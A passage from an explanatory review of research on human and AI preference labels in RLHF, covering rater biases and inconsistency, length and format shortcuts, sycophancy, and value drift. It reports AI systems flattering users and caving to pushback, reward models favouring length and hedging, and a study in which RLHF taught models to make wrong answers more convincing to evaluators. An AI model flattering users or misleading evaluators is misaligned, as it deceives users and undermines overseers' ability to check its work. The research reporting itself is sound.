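| LMArena | Members of the public, on answers to their own prompts | Headings, lists and bold text (+19) | Refusing (−31); cautious, noncommittal framing (−21) |
| HH-RLHF | Anthropic's crowdworkers | Direct advice instead of a clarifying question (+7) | Uncertainty or deflection (−14); going along with violent or illegal requests (−14) |
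| PRISM | 1,500 crowdworkers | Neutral, formal tone (+9) | Declining to give an opinion on a controversial topic (−14) |
| Community Alignment | Recruited annotators | Concrete, practical suggestions (+36) | Prose instead of lists (−48); emphasis on sustainability (−34) |
| Reddit | Users, by upvoting comments | Informal language or slang (+7) | Brief replies with no substance (−12) |

So people reward presentation, and not only because well-formatted answers tend to be longer. But Movva and colleagues estimate that 18% of Community Alignment's annotators prefer paragraphs to lists. Annotators disagreed about this more than about any other feature in the dataset.

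These features account for a good part of what the labels contain, but the share varies by dataset. Movva and colleagues compared predictions from the features with those of a reward model trained on the same data. On average, the features achieved 67% of the reward model's improvement over guessing. The figure was 93% for LMArena but only 30% for HH-RLHF, so the table omits most of what a reward model can learn from Anthropic's crowdworkers. Some of Community Alignment's annotators explained their choices in writing. An AI judge found that 60% of these explanations mentioned at least one feature active in the pair, compared with 33% for features picked at random.

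The effects are correlations, and the sustainability result shows how they can mislead. Three quarters of Community Alignment's annotators describe themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning, so hostility to environmentalism probably doesn't explain the result. In the examples, someone asks for stylish outfits for a formal event, and the rejected answer recommends renting clothes or buying them second-hand to be eco-friendly. Annotators were probably rejecting irrelevant moralising, but a reward model could still learn to mark down mentions of sustainability everywhere, including in answers to questions about it.

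### Votes for unsafe answers

In the LMArena pairs where the refusal feature was strongest, one model had usually refused a toxic request and the other had complied. Voters almost always chose the model that complied, even when its answer was sexual or violent. They also preferred sexual content when neither model refused. This preference was reversed in HH-RLHF and in PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset in which fulfilling a harmful request lowered an answer's win rate by as much as 34 points.

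Anthropic's crowdworkers did not necessarily have stricter morals than LMArena's voters. A person who asks LMArena for an erotic story will probably vote for the model that writes one. Some of the apparent preference for refusal in HH-RLHF also arises because some crowdworkers picked harmful replies, which Anthropic then labelled as rejected.

Movva and colleagues reversed the labels on the 1,000 LMArena pairs where the refusal feature was strongest. A small reward model trained on the original votes had scored 8.9% on the safety part of RewardBench 2, where guessing scores 25%. When trained with the reversed labels, it scored 46.2%, with no clear loss on other parts of the test. In effect, the researchers replaced the voters' judgement with their own on those pairs. They didn't use the reward model to train a policy, so the experiment doesn't show how such a policy would behave.

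The researchers compared tastes across datasets by having an AI judge look for the same features in 10,000 pairs of answers from each. Flippant jokes helped an answer on Reddit and LMArena but hurt it in HH-RLHF. LMArena's voters liked an informal tone, which PRISM's raters disliked more than any other feature in the comparison. Developers often mix such datasets. A reward model trained on the mixture receives only prompts and answers, so it can satisfy both audiences only if the prompts indicate which one is judging.

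### Does a changed score mean there was no preference?

Raters also contradict themselves. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that many of the judgements used in RLHF may not reflect genuine preferences. They draw on survey research going back to 1964, when the political scientist Philip Converse reported that people asked the same political question months apart often gave almost unrelated answers.

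Ghafouri and colleagues looked for cases in which one person had rated two very similar prompts, or answers to them, and counted the ratings as inconsistent if they differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale. In PRISM, where people rated answers with a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", 136 of 683 pairs (20%) were inconsistent. In PluriHarms, where 100 people rated how harmful various requests were, 240 of 673 pairs (36%) were inconsistent. They also report that the median rater was inconsistent on 56% of similar pairs in PRISM and 37% in PluriHarms.

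There is reason to doubt the 56% figure. A robustness check in the same paper gives a similar rate, 55%, but among 43,933 PRISM pairs instead of 683. PRISM has about 8,000 conversations, most of which open with four answers to one prompt. Four answers make six pairs, or about 48,000 pairs across the dataset, so the larger pool probably consists mostly of different answers to the same prompt, which raters are supposed to score differently.

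Only 65 of the 136 inconsistent pairs involved identical answers, and 44 of these came from the same model. These 44 are the best evidence in PRISM. One person rated the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Ghafouri and colleagues attributed 25 of the 44 cases to the rater having no attitude, 14 to preferences made up on the spot, four to confusion or inattention, and one to a real but unsettled view. But they sorted the cases largely by subject matter. They put all 18 generic exchanges, such as greetings and thanks, in the no-attitude group because they could think of no preference that would explain the scores. They acknowledge that this is an interpretation, and that they can't estimate how common such cases are because they examined only inconsistent ratings.

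Context could explain some of the changes. PRISM's raters saw up to four answers side by side, so a bland greeting might look poor next to a warmer one and perfect next to a reply that made no sense. Matching the prompt, answer and model doesn't hold the neighbouring answers constant. Kirk and colleagues also warn that the slider adds noise, since giving a score is harder than picking a winner.

A rater's scores can also change while their preference stays the same. Someone who gives two answers 90 and 60 on Monday and 70 and 40 on Friday has lowered both scores by 20 points, but the preference pair is the same. And if two answers are so close that a rater picks the first 60% of the time, asking twice will produce conflicting labels in 48% of cases, even though the rater has a weak but real preference. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that such weak preferences can be worth training on.

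Their case is stronger in PluriHarms, although it rests on only seven pairs of prompts. In four of these, the researchers think one prompt is more harmful than the other, so a difference in ratings may be correct. In the three they consider equivalent, 29% of the paired ratings differed by more than 15 points and 17% by more than 30. Two of the prompts asked how to push a nuclear reactor past its safety systems, and one person rated them 100 and 0, a gap too large for a near-tie to explain. The average rating was 80 for one wording and 65 for the other, so the wording moved many people in the same direction. Adding raters would not average out an effect they share, and a model trained on the ratings could learn to respond to the wording too.

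Ghafouri and colleagues also compare more and less consistent raters, and find that the more consistent half gave harm ratings 13 points higher. They used another measure of consistency here, the spread of a person's ratings within a theme such as self-harm, relative to the spread across random prompts. But a rater who carefully separates mild requests from severe ones will also have a wide spread within a theme. Removing the "inconsistent" raters could therefore remove some of the most discerning ones and leave a stricter average.

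A better test would show people the same pair again, with the same alternatives, once they have had time to forget it. If people mostly contradicted their own earlier labels on pairs that also divided other raters, near-ties would be the likely cause. If they did so just as often on pairs where nearly all other raters agreed, carelessness or having no opinion would be more plausible. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5% to 8% of each rater's items, which would add little to the cost of a dataset.

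### Experts with different standards

Hiring experts doesn't remove the disagreement. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists practised together for 90 minutes, then scored 360 language model answers to invented messages about mental health. They rated every answer on eight five-point scales.

The researchers measured agreement among the three psychiatrists with the intraclass correlation, which estimates how much of the variation in ratings comes from real differences between the answers. By convention, values below 0.40 are poor. The correlation ranged from 0.087 for boundaries (how clearly an answer explained the limits of an AI system's role) to 0.295 for active listening. Averaging the three psychiatrists' ratings raised the range to between 0.22 and 0.56. Krippendorff's alpha, a second statistic that is 1 for perfect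 agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, was −0.20 for boundaries.

Interviews explained much of the disagreement about boundaries. One psychiatrist gave high marks only when an answer explicitly reminded the user that it came from an AI, and gave 332 of the 360 answers a 2. Another was satisfied if an answer suggested professional help and didn't claim to be therapy. When the second gave a 4, the first almost always gave a 2. Averaging those scores produces a 3, which reflects neither psychiatrist's judgement.

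These statistics probably exaggerate the problem for preference training, though, because both count a difference in strictness as disagreement. A psychiatrist who gives two answers a 2 has no preference between them on that scale, which is different from preferring the one a colleague rated lower. Strictness cancels out when each person compares two answers, just as a constant added to both scores cancels out of the Bradley-Terry formula. Jafari and colleagues didn't ask the psychiatrists to choose between answers, so the study can't show how often they would have picked the same one. Agreement statistics also tend to be low when most answers are about equally good, because there is little real variation to agree on.

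The psychiatrist who was strictest about boundaries also considered the answers the safest, giving them the highest harm scores (an average of 4.73 for severity) on a scale where 5 means "no foreseeable harm". Jafari and colleagues read the scale backwards and take these scores as a sign that the psychiatrist found the answers more dangerous than the other raters did. The ratings don't reflect a generally stricter outlook. A person can think an answer is safe and still find it inadequate, and one overall label would hide that.

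The psychiatrists disagreed somewhat more on the most serious subjects. Ratings differed from the three psychiatrists' mean by an average of 0.60 points for answers about either suicidal thoughts or hallucinations, compared with 0.46 for answers about ADHD. With only three raters, who scored each answer once, the study can't separate differences between psychiatrists from each one's own inconsistency.

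### What one label leaves out

Most preference training uses none of this detail. If a rater scores one pair of answers 90 and 88, another 90 and 10, and a third 12 and 5, all three pairs get the same label, with the first answer chosen and the second rejected. The label also leaves out the rater's reasons.

Converting ratings into labels can also hide how close some judgements were. When Movva and colleagues prepared PRISM for their regression, they compared only the highest-rated and lowest-rated answers to each prompt. For Reddit, they kept a pair only if the winning comment had at least ten upvotes and at least twice as many as the losing one. These are sensible ways to reduce noise, but they make people's preferences look more clear-cut than they are.

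Most large public datasets similarly lose disagreement between people, because they keep only one label per pair. Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank (2025), in *Position*, cite an analysis by Zhang and colleagues of MultiPref and HelpSteer2, two datasets with several human ratings per example. The analysis found disagreement in more than 30% of examples, and plain error accounted for less than a quarter of those cases. Such disagreement limits how well any model can predict a choice, but it also contains information about what people want.

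Majority voting can distort that information. If 60% of people prefer answer A to answer B, and one randomly chosen person labels each such pair, A wins 60% of the time and the best-fitting reward gap is 0.41. If five people vote instead and the dataset records only the winner, A wins 68% of the time and the gap nearly doubles, to 0.77. With 101 voters, A would win about 98% of the time, so a mild majority preference would look almost unanimous.

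A large dataset can make up for some of the loss. Movva and colleagues recovered their features from binary labels. A reward model can learn that accuracy matters more than tone if the two vary separately across many pairs, but it can't learn the relative importance of qualities that always occur together. Graded ratings have drawbacks too, since people use scales differently, and Kirk and colleagues note that ratings are harder than rankings to compare between people. They still argue for collecting ratings, because researchers can turn them into rankings later but can't do the reverse.

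### When an AI model supplies the label

UltraFeedback also began with graded judgements, but they came from GPT-4, which scored four answers to each prompt for instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. The versions that developers commonly use for DPO reduce these scores to one chosen and one rejected answer. The labels record how GPT-4 interpreted written criteria, so people's preferences enter only indirectly, through those criteria and GPT-4's own training.

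AI labels tend to be consistent but biased, and their consistency can mislead. If people are split 60–40 between two answers and the model picks the same one every time, the data will show a unanimous preference that people don't have. Xu and colleagues warn that AI judges often have to name a single winner even when people's preferences differ.

AI-written labels also show consistent preferences, though these may not be unique to AI judges. The seven datasets in Movva and colleagues' study of human feedback include the preference data for Tülu 3, which GPT-4o mostly labelled. In that dataset, win rates were 34 points lower for very short replies, 13 points lower for answers without formatting, and 20 points lower for answers that remarked on being an AI. Fulfilling a request that broke content guidelines, instead of refusing, raised the win rate by 10 points, so using an AI judge didn't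 guarantee a preference for safe answers. The prompts and answers differ from those in the other datasets, so it is impossible to say how much of this is due to the judge. To isolate the judge's effect, researchers would need both people and the model to label the same pairs.

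## Which kinds of judgement change behaviour most?

Preference labels can reward clear formatting, accuracy, caution and other qualities at once, but training doesn't transfer all of these equally well. InstructGPT is a useful first comparison because OpenAI measured several kinds of behaviour in the same models. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes how about 40 contractors wrote example answers and ranked sets of four to nine model outputs. OpenAI used this data to train GPT-3, a base model with 175 billion parameters, through SFT and PPO.

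The contractors who produced the training data preferred InstructGPT's answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time. They also preferred them to the supervised fine-tuned model's 73% of the time, so the gain didn't come from supervised fine-tuning alone. Contractors who had produced no training data made similar choices. On tasks such as summarising, where an answer should use only information from the prompt, 21% of InstructGPT's answers contained made-up facts, compared with 41% of GPT-3's.

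Toxicity and bias changed much less in automatic tests of the 175-billion-parameter models. The last column of the table gives results for the version OpenAI called InstructGPT, which it trained by mixing pretraining text into PPO to protect the model's other skills.

| Test | GPT-3 | SFT | PPO | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA: true answers | 28% | 52% | 76% | 71% |
| TruthfulQA: true and informative answers | 25% | 27% | 75% | 69% |
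| Toxicity, no special instruction | 0.231 | 0.211 | 0.228 | 0.234 |
| Toxicity, respectful text requested | 0.233 | 0.199 | 0.205 | 0.196 |
| Toxicity, offensive text requested | 0.285 | 0.256 | 0.427 | 0.400 |
| Winogender (higher means less biased) | 0.735 | 0.503 | 0.618 | 0.737 |
| CrowS-Pairs (higher means less biased) | 0.410 | 0.241 | 0.326 | 0.413 |

SFT nearly doubled the share of true answers on TruthfulQA, but many of them gave too little information to be useful. The large rise in answers that were both true and informative came with PPO. This comparison is approximate because PPO started from a more lightly trained SFT model than the one in the table. The scores also come from classifier models rather than people. Ouyang and colleagues describe the improvement over GPT-3 in human ratings as small but significant, although the smallest InstructGPT model, with 1.3 billion parameters,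 did slightly worse than a GPT-3 of the same size.

InstructGPT was less toxic than GPT-3 only when the prompt asked for respectful text, and the SFT model did about as well. When the prompt asked for "maximally biased and offensive language", InstructGPT's toxicity score was 40% higher than GPT-3's. OpenAI had put helpfulness to the user first during training, so preference training transferred judgements about following instructions, and the model learned to do what users asked.

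The two bias tests compare the probabilities a model assigns to pairs of sentences, such as one in which a mechanic is "he" and one in which the mechanic is "she". A model that assigns both the same probability gets the top score of 1. InstructGPT scored the same as GPT-3, and worse when told to be respectful. But a model that becomes more certain about everything will also score worse, so these tests are weak evidence about stereotypes.

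Preference training may have little effect on social bias because raters compare two answers at a time, and the bias shows only across many answers. A rater who sees two answers about one mechanic can't tell that the model makes nearly every mechanic a man. This explanation is consistent with the differences between racial and religious groups that remained after Anthropic's later training.

### Why length and format transfer so easily

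A feature lowers a reward model's loss most when it often differs between the two answers and helps to predict the label. Suppose length differs in every pair, and the longer answer wins 60% of the time. Suppose also that in 5% of pairs just one answer contains a factual error, and the accurate answer wins 80% of those. A reward model that scores all answers equally has an average loss of 0.693. Using length to predict the label reduces that loss by 0.020. Using errors reduces it by 0.193 on the affected pairs, but by only 0.010 across the dataset. Length therefore reduces the average loss twice as much, even though labellers care far more about accuracy. Length is also easier to detect, since recognising an error takes knowledge of the subject.

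Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, measured how much of the effect of preference training comes from response length. They trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models with PPO on three datasets, each with a different source of labels.

| | WebGPT (human labels) | Stack Exchange (upvotes) | RLCD (AI-generated labels) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs in which the longer answer won | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
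| Correlation between length and reward | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Average tokens per answer, before and after PPO | 100, 230 | 203, 257 | 59, 94 |
| Share of reward gain not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Win rate over SFT with the learned reward | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate over SFT with a length-only reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |

Singhal and colleagues separated the effect of length from other improvements by sorting answers into bands of 20 tokens and comparing rewards before and after training within each band. On WebGPT, almost all of the reward gain disappeared. They then replaced the reward model with a formula that rewarded only closeness to a target length, and the resulting models won about as often as those trained with the reward model.

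Simulated AI raters decided these win rates, and they may have their own bias towards long answers, but that bias can't fully explain the results. When the researchers sampled eight answers from the SFT model and picked the longest, that answer won only 48% of comparisons on WebGPT and 52% on RLCD. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty discourages padding and repetition, so a model trained to write more learns to be more descriptive.

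Reward follows length closely even though the longer WebGPT answer won only 56% of the time. Singhal and colleagues found that the reward models had almost no confidence about most pairs, and that where they were confident, they usually favoured the longer answer, even when that was the wrong choice. Balancing the data by length had mixed results. On WebGPT, it left the reward model barely better than guessing. On Stack Exchange, it led to a policy that wrote shorter answers than the SFT model and beat the ordinary PPO policy in 57% of comparisons. On RLCD, the correlation between reward and length hardly fell.

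Researchers can also isolate a feature by rewriting an answer so that little else changes. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to make answers longer, more structured, heavier in jargon, more flattering or vaguer. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature, and the study compared the majority choice with the choices of four reward models and three AI judges. People and reward models largely agreed in favouring structured answers. For jargon and vagueness, the reward models disagreed with the human majority on more than half of the pairs. In the reward models' training data, when only one answer in a pair contained jargon, it was the chosen answer 54.4% of the time. Training may have turned this slight imbalance in the labels into a strong preference.

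*From Lists to Emojis* (2024) reports that adding less than 1% of biased examples to a debiased dataset was enough to give reward models a substantial preference for particular formats. Policies trained with PPO or repeated rounds of DPO then exploited this preference.

Raters can also easily see how confident an answer sounds, and training can make answers sound more or less confident. OpenAI's instructions encouraged InstructGPT's labellers to reward humility about uncertain claims. When asked what happens if a cannonball hits a pumpkin at high speed, the model replied that there was no way to predict the result accurately. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that the reward model had learned to reward hedging for its own sake.

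*Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning* (Ye, Zheng and Zhang, 2025) calls such features shortcuts, meaning that they predict the label in the training data but aren't what the labellers wanted. An ordinary reward model's scores correlated strongly with length, and less strongly with an agreeable tone and flattery. Adding terms to the loss that discourage reliance on these features brought the correlations close to zero. But this didn't teach the model to recognise better content. Its accuracy on RM-Bench, a test of subtle differences in content and style, was only 71.0%, compared with 70.1% for a well-known conventional reward model of the same size. Both models were right less than half the time on the hardest comparisons.

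*Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) finds a consistent but modest difference in length between chosen and rejected answers in its human preference data, and concludes that length alone can't distinguish them. Such a modest difference could still have a large effect on behaviour. Length may be a poor predictor of individual choices, but if a reward model scores longer answers slightly higher on average, the policy can raise its score on every prompt by writing longer answers.

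### Refusal can move in either direction

InstructGPT's training rewarded compliance, and the model became more willing to write offensive text. Labels that favour refusal don't always make a model refuse more. In the experiment by Razin and colleagues, training on such labels from an AI judge cut refusals of unsafe requests by more than half, and refusals rose only after the researchers changed the training. Reversing people's LMArena votes against refusals also made Movva and colleagues' reward model far better at judging safety.

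Refusal can nevertheless look unimportant across a whole dataset. *Preference learning in shades of gray* concludes that refusal is not a strong distinguishing factor in human preference. A feature that appears in few pairs explains few labels, even if it determines the label in most of the pairs where it appears. Dataset-wide counts of how often a feature predicts the label can therefore understate its effect on the prompts where it matters.

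Judges can also undervalue caution when the request is harmless. In *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026), which examines AI answers to clinical cases, the winning answers were systematically longer, and preference was negatively associated with the qualities most important for patient safety. Models made many more accuracy and harmlessness errors on longer cases, but still rarely declined to answer or recommended escalation.

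### Raters can reward only the truth they can check

InstructGPT made up facts less often on tasks where the prompt contained the source text, which let labellers check the answer against it. Without a source text, a rater may have to judge an answer by how convincing it sounds, or by whether it agrees with what the user already thinks. Researchers use the term "sycophancy" for inappropriate agreement and flattery.

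*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) found sycophancy in five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. When a user suggested a wrong answer, even tentatively, accuracy fell by up to 27%. When a user challenged a correct answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions.

To find out whether human labels encourage this, Sharma and colleagues had GPT-4 judge how the answers in 15,000 pairs from Anthropic's helpfulness data differed on 23 features. They then used the features to predict which answers the crowdworkers chose. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors, and being truthful also made an answer more likely to be chosen, but no feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about six percentage points.

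"Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models" also reports a test of the reward model used to train Claude 2, which had learned from human judgements of helpfulness and AI judgements of harmlessness. Across 266 common misconceptions, the reward model preferred a persuasive answer that endorsed the misconception to a plain correction 95% of the time. This figure exaggerates the appeal of agreement, because the persuasive answers had a large advantage in style and detail. Each was the best of 4,096 attempts according to another reward model, while the plain corrections gave no explanation. When the correction explained the user's mistake, the reward model usually preferred it, though it still chose the persuasive answer for 45% of the hardest misconceptions. Crowdworkers without access to fact-checking tools also usually preferred the explained correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions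 got harder.

During reinforcement learning, Claude 2 became more likely to tailor its feedback to the user's tastes and to repeat users' mistakes, though it was already sycophantic when that stage began. Sharma and colleagues also used the reward model to pick the best of several responses from another model. Choosing from more responses, up to 32, reduced both the repetition of mistakes and agreement with wrong answers. The same reward model can therefore increase or reduce a form of sycophancy, depending on the starting model and the method of optimisation.

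Users are often right, so agreeing with them isn't always a fault. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) used an AI grader to assess whether users' claims were valid and how far each answer agreed with them. In Anthropic's HH-RLHF data, the chosen answer agreed with the user more than the rejected one in 35.5% of pairs and less in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 points. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena and only 1.5 in Community Alignment. The researchers conclude that the preference for agreement is weak and often largest where agreeing is appropriate.

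Their Chatbot Arena results fit this conclusion less well. Agreeable answers led by 14.2 points when users made valid factual claims, but by 23.4 points when users made invalid claims about moral or personal matters. In Community Alignment, less agreeable answers led slightly on such invalid claims. Chatbot Arena's voters judge replies to their own prompts, so some may be rewarding a model for taking their side.

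AI judges can also push models towards flattery and inappropriate agreement. In Bharadwaj and colleagues' experiment, people chose the flattering version of an answer about half the time, while AI judges chose it roughly 75% to 85% of the time. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small Llama model against AI-written grading criteria that emphasised values such as empathy and supportiveness. It agreed inappropriately 3 percentage points more often than models trained with criteria that suppressed those values. The researchers had selected values likely to have this effect, and randomly chosen values shifted behaviour in both directions.

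OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT on 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw it three days later. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (May 2025), the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

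OpenAI's standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy among its launch checks and released the update. The account is a diagnosis made afterwards, with no experiment to isolate the effect of the ratings, but it describes a setting in which the raters were also the people being flattered.

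### When training makes errors harder to spot

Raters can also approve more answers without the answers becoming more accurate. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested this with questions about long passages and with programming problems. For the passages, they trained Llama 2 7B with PPO against two reward models, one trained on Chatbot Arena votes and the other on people's judgements of arguments about such passages. For programming, they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest available tests, instead of using human judgements. They chose this rule because their evaluators also relied on a few simple tests.

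People then judged the models' answers to 250 questions of each type, with three minutes for each passage question and ten for each program. The researchers compared these judgements with the correct answers.

| | Passages, Chatbot Arena reward | Passages, task-specific reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in approval (percentage points) | 9.4 | 6.0 | 14.3 |
| Evaluators' error rate before training | 40.8% | 42.9% | 31.3% |
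| Evaluators' error rate after training | 48.2% | 58.5% | 45.7% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. With the task-specific reward, evaluators became less accurate than a coin toss. On passage questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, evaluators accepted 65% of its answers, up from 41%. The trained model learned to select or invent supporting evidence and to build consistent but false arguments. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read but contained fewer of the errors people usually look for.

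These results show that ordinary training can make mistakes more convincing, even when nobody designs a reward for deception. They are weaker evidence of how common the problem is in larger models. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, more than Llama 2's standard limit of 4,096, so the model may not have been able to improve its answers much. Evaluators with more time or better tools might also have caught more errors.

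### Do the gains carry over to a new subject?

Preference training on one type of text might not improve a model's output on another. In *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) trained models to summarise informal Reddit posts and tested them on news articles. They also trained models on an engineering forum and tested them on a cooking forum.

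They compared PPO and DPO with three other training methods. GRPO, like PPO, trains on newly written answers, but rewards each answer by comparing it with others for the same prompt. ORPO, like DPO, uses fixed pairs, and combines imitating the chosen answer with a penalty on the rejected one. KTO needs only individual answers marked desirable or undesirable. The table shows how often GPT-5-nano, an AI judge, preferred summaries by Llama 3.1 8B to human-written ones.

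| Training on Reddit data | Reddit posts | News articles |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 16% |
| SFT | 60% | 36% |
| SFT, then ORPO | 61% | 35% |
| SFT, then KTO | 81% | 51% |
| SFT, then DPO | 90% | 58% |
| SFT, then GRPO | 63% | 59% |
| SFT, then PPO | 44% | 60% |

In experiments by Karouzos and colleagues, DPO improved on SFT by 30 points on Reddit summaries and 22 on news summaries, so nearly three quarters of its improvement carried over. They conclude that methods trained on fixed data transfer poorly, because DPO's win rate was 32 points lower on news than on Reddit, while GRPO's was only 4 points lower. But the two methods did about equally well on news, and DPO's gap is larger because it did much better on Reddit. PPO made the Reddit summaries worse and the news summaries better, which is hard to explain as the transfer of a preference learned from Reddit.

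The result also depends on the model, as the same DPO training changed OLMo 3 7B little on either kind of text. On the forum questions, DPO did not improve Llama's engineering answers over SFT, so there was no gain to transfer. The judge also often approved of cooking advice written in the style of an engineer. The researchers nevertheless take Llama's almost equal win rates for engineering and cooking as a sign that helpfulness transfers well.

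Adding news examples to the SFT stage raised DPO's win rate on news from 58% to 69%. In another approach, a larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, wrote new summaries, which were used as the chosen answers, with the original summaries as the rejected ones. DPO on these pairs reached 79%, but SFT on the new summaries reached 83% without any comparisons, and a tenth of the data worked equally well. Most of this improvement therefore seems to come from imitating a stronger writer.

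The improvement came with a loss of variety. Karouzos and colleagues generated 16 summaries for each of 500 prompts and measured how much they differed in meaning, on a scale where 0 means no difference. SFT on a mixture of Reddit and news examples scored 0.30, and DPO on Reddit data alone scored 0.23. The methods that use fixed data scored only 0.06 to 0.07 when trained on the larger model's summaries. Near-identical summaries of an article may be acceptable, but the same loss of variety would matter more in fiction or brainstorming, which the researchers did not test.

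### How the kinds of judgement compare

Preference training most reliably changes an answer's overall appeal and presentation, which raters notice in almost every pair of answers they compare. The evidence for an effect on social bias is weakest. A finer ranking isn't possible because the figures below come from different models, tests and judges. Political and moral opinions also need separate measures.

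| Kind of judgement | Measured change | Measure used | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness and overall appeal | InstructGPT beat GPT-3 in 85% of comparisons and the SFT model in 73% | Contractors' choices | Strong; contractors outside the training group made similar choices |
| Length | Answers became 27% to 130% longer | Tokens before and after PPO | Strong for small models; three datasets with different labels |
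| Format | Under 1% of biased data created a substantial format preference | Reward models' choices and trained policies' answers | Moderate; people also like structure, so some of the change is wanted |
| Refusal of harmful requests | Refusals fell from 74% to 33% in one experiment and rose with different pairs | AI judge's classification | Moderate; effects can be large, but their direction depends on the pairs |
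| Truth, with the source available | Made-up facts fell from 41% to 21% | Contractors' ratings | Moderate; one set of models, and the figure includes the effect of SFT |
| Truth that is hard to check | Approval rose by 6 to 14 points with little gain in correctness | Timed human verdicts compared with correct answers | Moderate; small models, and no human labels in the programming reward |
| Agreement with users' errors | Some forms increased and others decreased | Tests during and after optimisation for Claude 2's reward model | Moderate that labels sometimes favour it; weak on how much training adds |
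| Toxicity | Almost none without a request for respectful text (0.231 to 0.234) | Automatic toxicity classifier | Moderate; human ratings agreed, but training had put helpfulness first |
| Social bias | Almost none (0.735 to 0.737 on Winogender) | Probabilities of paired sentences | Weak; the measure confuses bias with certainty |

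## Does preference training change a model's values and opinions?

Preference training can greatly change a model's opinions when the chosen and rejected answers take opposite sides. But commonly used datasets contain few such pairs, and supervised fine-tuning (SFT) has often settled much of what a model says about immigration or abortion before preference training begins. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) tracked models' opinions through both stages to find out when they changed.

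### Measuring a stance

The researchers took their questions from the value-related conversations in PRISM and kept 50 on each of 11 topics, such as "Should we close the gates and stop immigration?" Each model answered every question five times. GPT-4o then estimated the probabilities that each answer supported the topic, was neutral or opposed it. A model's stance on a topic is the average of these probabilities over its 250 answers. Two of the researchers checked 100 of GPT-4o's classifications and agreed with 92% of them.

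Under this narrow definition of a value, an answer that sets out both sides of the abortion debate counts as neutral, and so does a refusal to discuss it.

Bhatia and colleagues use two measures of change. Drift magnitude is the change in a stance's average probability from the start to the end of a training stage, so a rise in support from 0.60 to 0.75 is a drift of 0.15. Drift time is the share of training steps that pass before the stance comes within the margin of error of its highest or lowest point. A short drift time means little if the stance hardly moved, because it was then close to those points from the start.

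### Opinions copied from example answers

Bhatia and colleagues trained four base models, two from Llama 3 and two from Qwen3, on either of two SFT datasets, WildChat or Alpaca. WildChat contains real conversations between people and OpenAI's chatbots, and Alpaca contains instructions and answers that an older OpenAI model wrote. Developers use both to teach a model to follow instructions, and neither is meant to teach opinions.

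Training on WildChat or Alpaca still changed the opinions the model expressed. In the 3-billion-parameter Llama model, training on WildChat raised the probability of a neutral answer about immigration by 0.38, and nearly all of that change came within the first tenth of training. Training the same model on Alpaca changed that probability by only 0.01 but raised the probability of an answer supporting immigration by 0.15.

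The difference matches the datasets. Among the examples related to their 11 topics, the researchers classified 72% of WildChat's as neutral and 67% of Alpaca's as supportive. Of 500 neutral WildChat examples that they examined more closely, 62% were refusals and 38% were balanced discussions. Much of the neutrality the models learned was therefore probably a habit of declining to answer.

### Smaller changes from ordinary preference data

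Bhatia and colleagues next applied preference training with PPO, DPO or SimPO. They used about 61,000 pairs from either UltraFeedback, which GPT-4 labelled, or HH-RLHF, which Anthropic's crowdworkers labelled. They conclude that this training caused "minimal to no value drift".

Some of the researchers' results for UltraFeedback don't fit that description. Support for action on climate change rose by 0.20 with PPO and 0.27 with SimPO. Support for immigration rose by 0.18 with SimPO, more than the 0.15 that the researchers present as an effect of SFT on Alpaca. Other shifts were much smaller, and DPO changed support on these topics by only 0.01 or 0.02. Ordinary preference training usually had a smaller effect than SFT on WildChat, but some of the changes are large enough for users to notice.

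Nearly all of the increase in support came from answers that had been neutral. Perhaps preference training taught the model to stop refusing, and the answers it gave instead happened to be favourable. The published stance scores can't confirm this because they don't separate refusals from balanced answers.

Bhatia and colleagues attribute the small drifts to a small value gap, meaning that the chosen and rejected answers express nearly the same values. They measured the gap as the distance between the two answers' stance probabilities:

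gap = √[ (s⁺ − s⁻)² + (n⁺ − n⁻)² + (o⁺ − o⁻)² ]

Here s, n and o are the probabilities that an answer is supportive, neutral or opposed, with a plus for the chosen answer and a minus for the rejected one. If the chosen answer is certainly supportive and the rejected one certainly opposed, the gap is 1.41, the largest possible. If the chosen answer is 80% likely to be supportive and 20% likely to be neutral, and the rejected one is 70% and 30% likely, the gap is 0.14. Most of the relevant pairs in both datasets had very small gaps. The answers differed mainly in length, tone and style, so the pairs carried little information about values.

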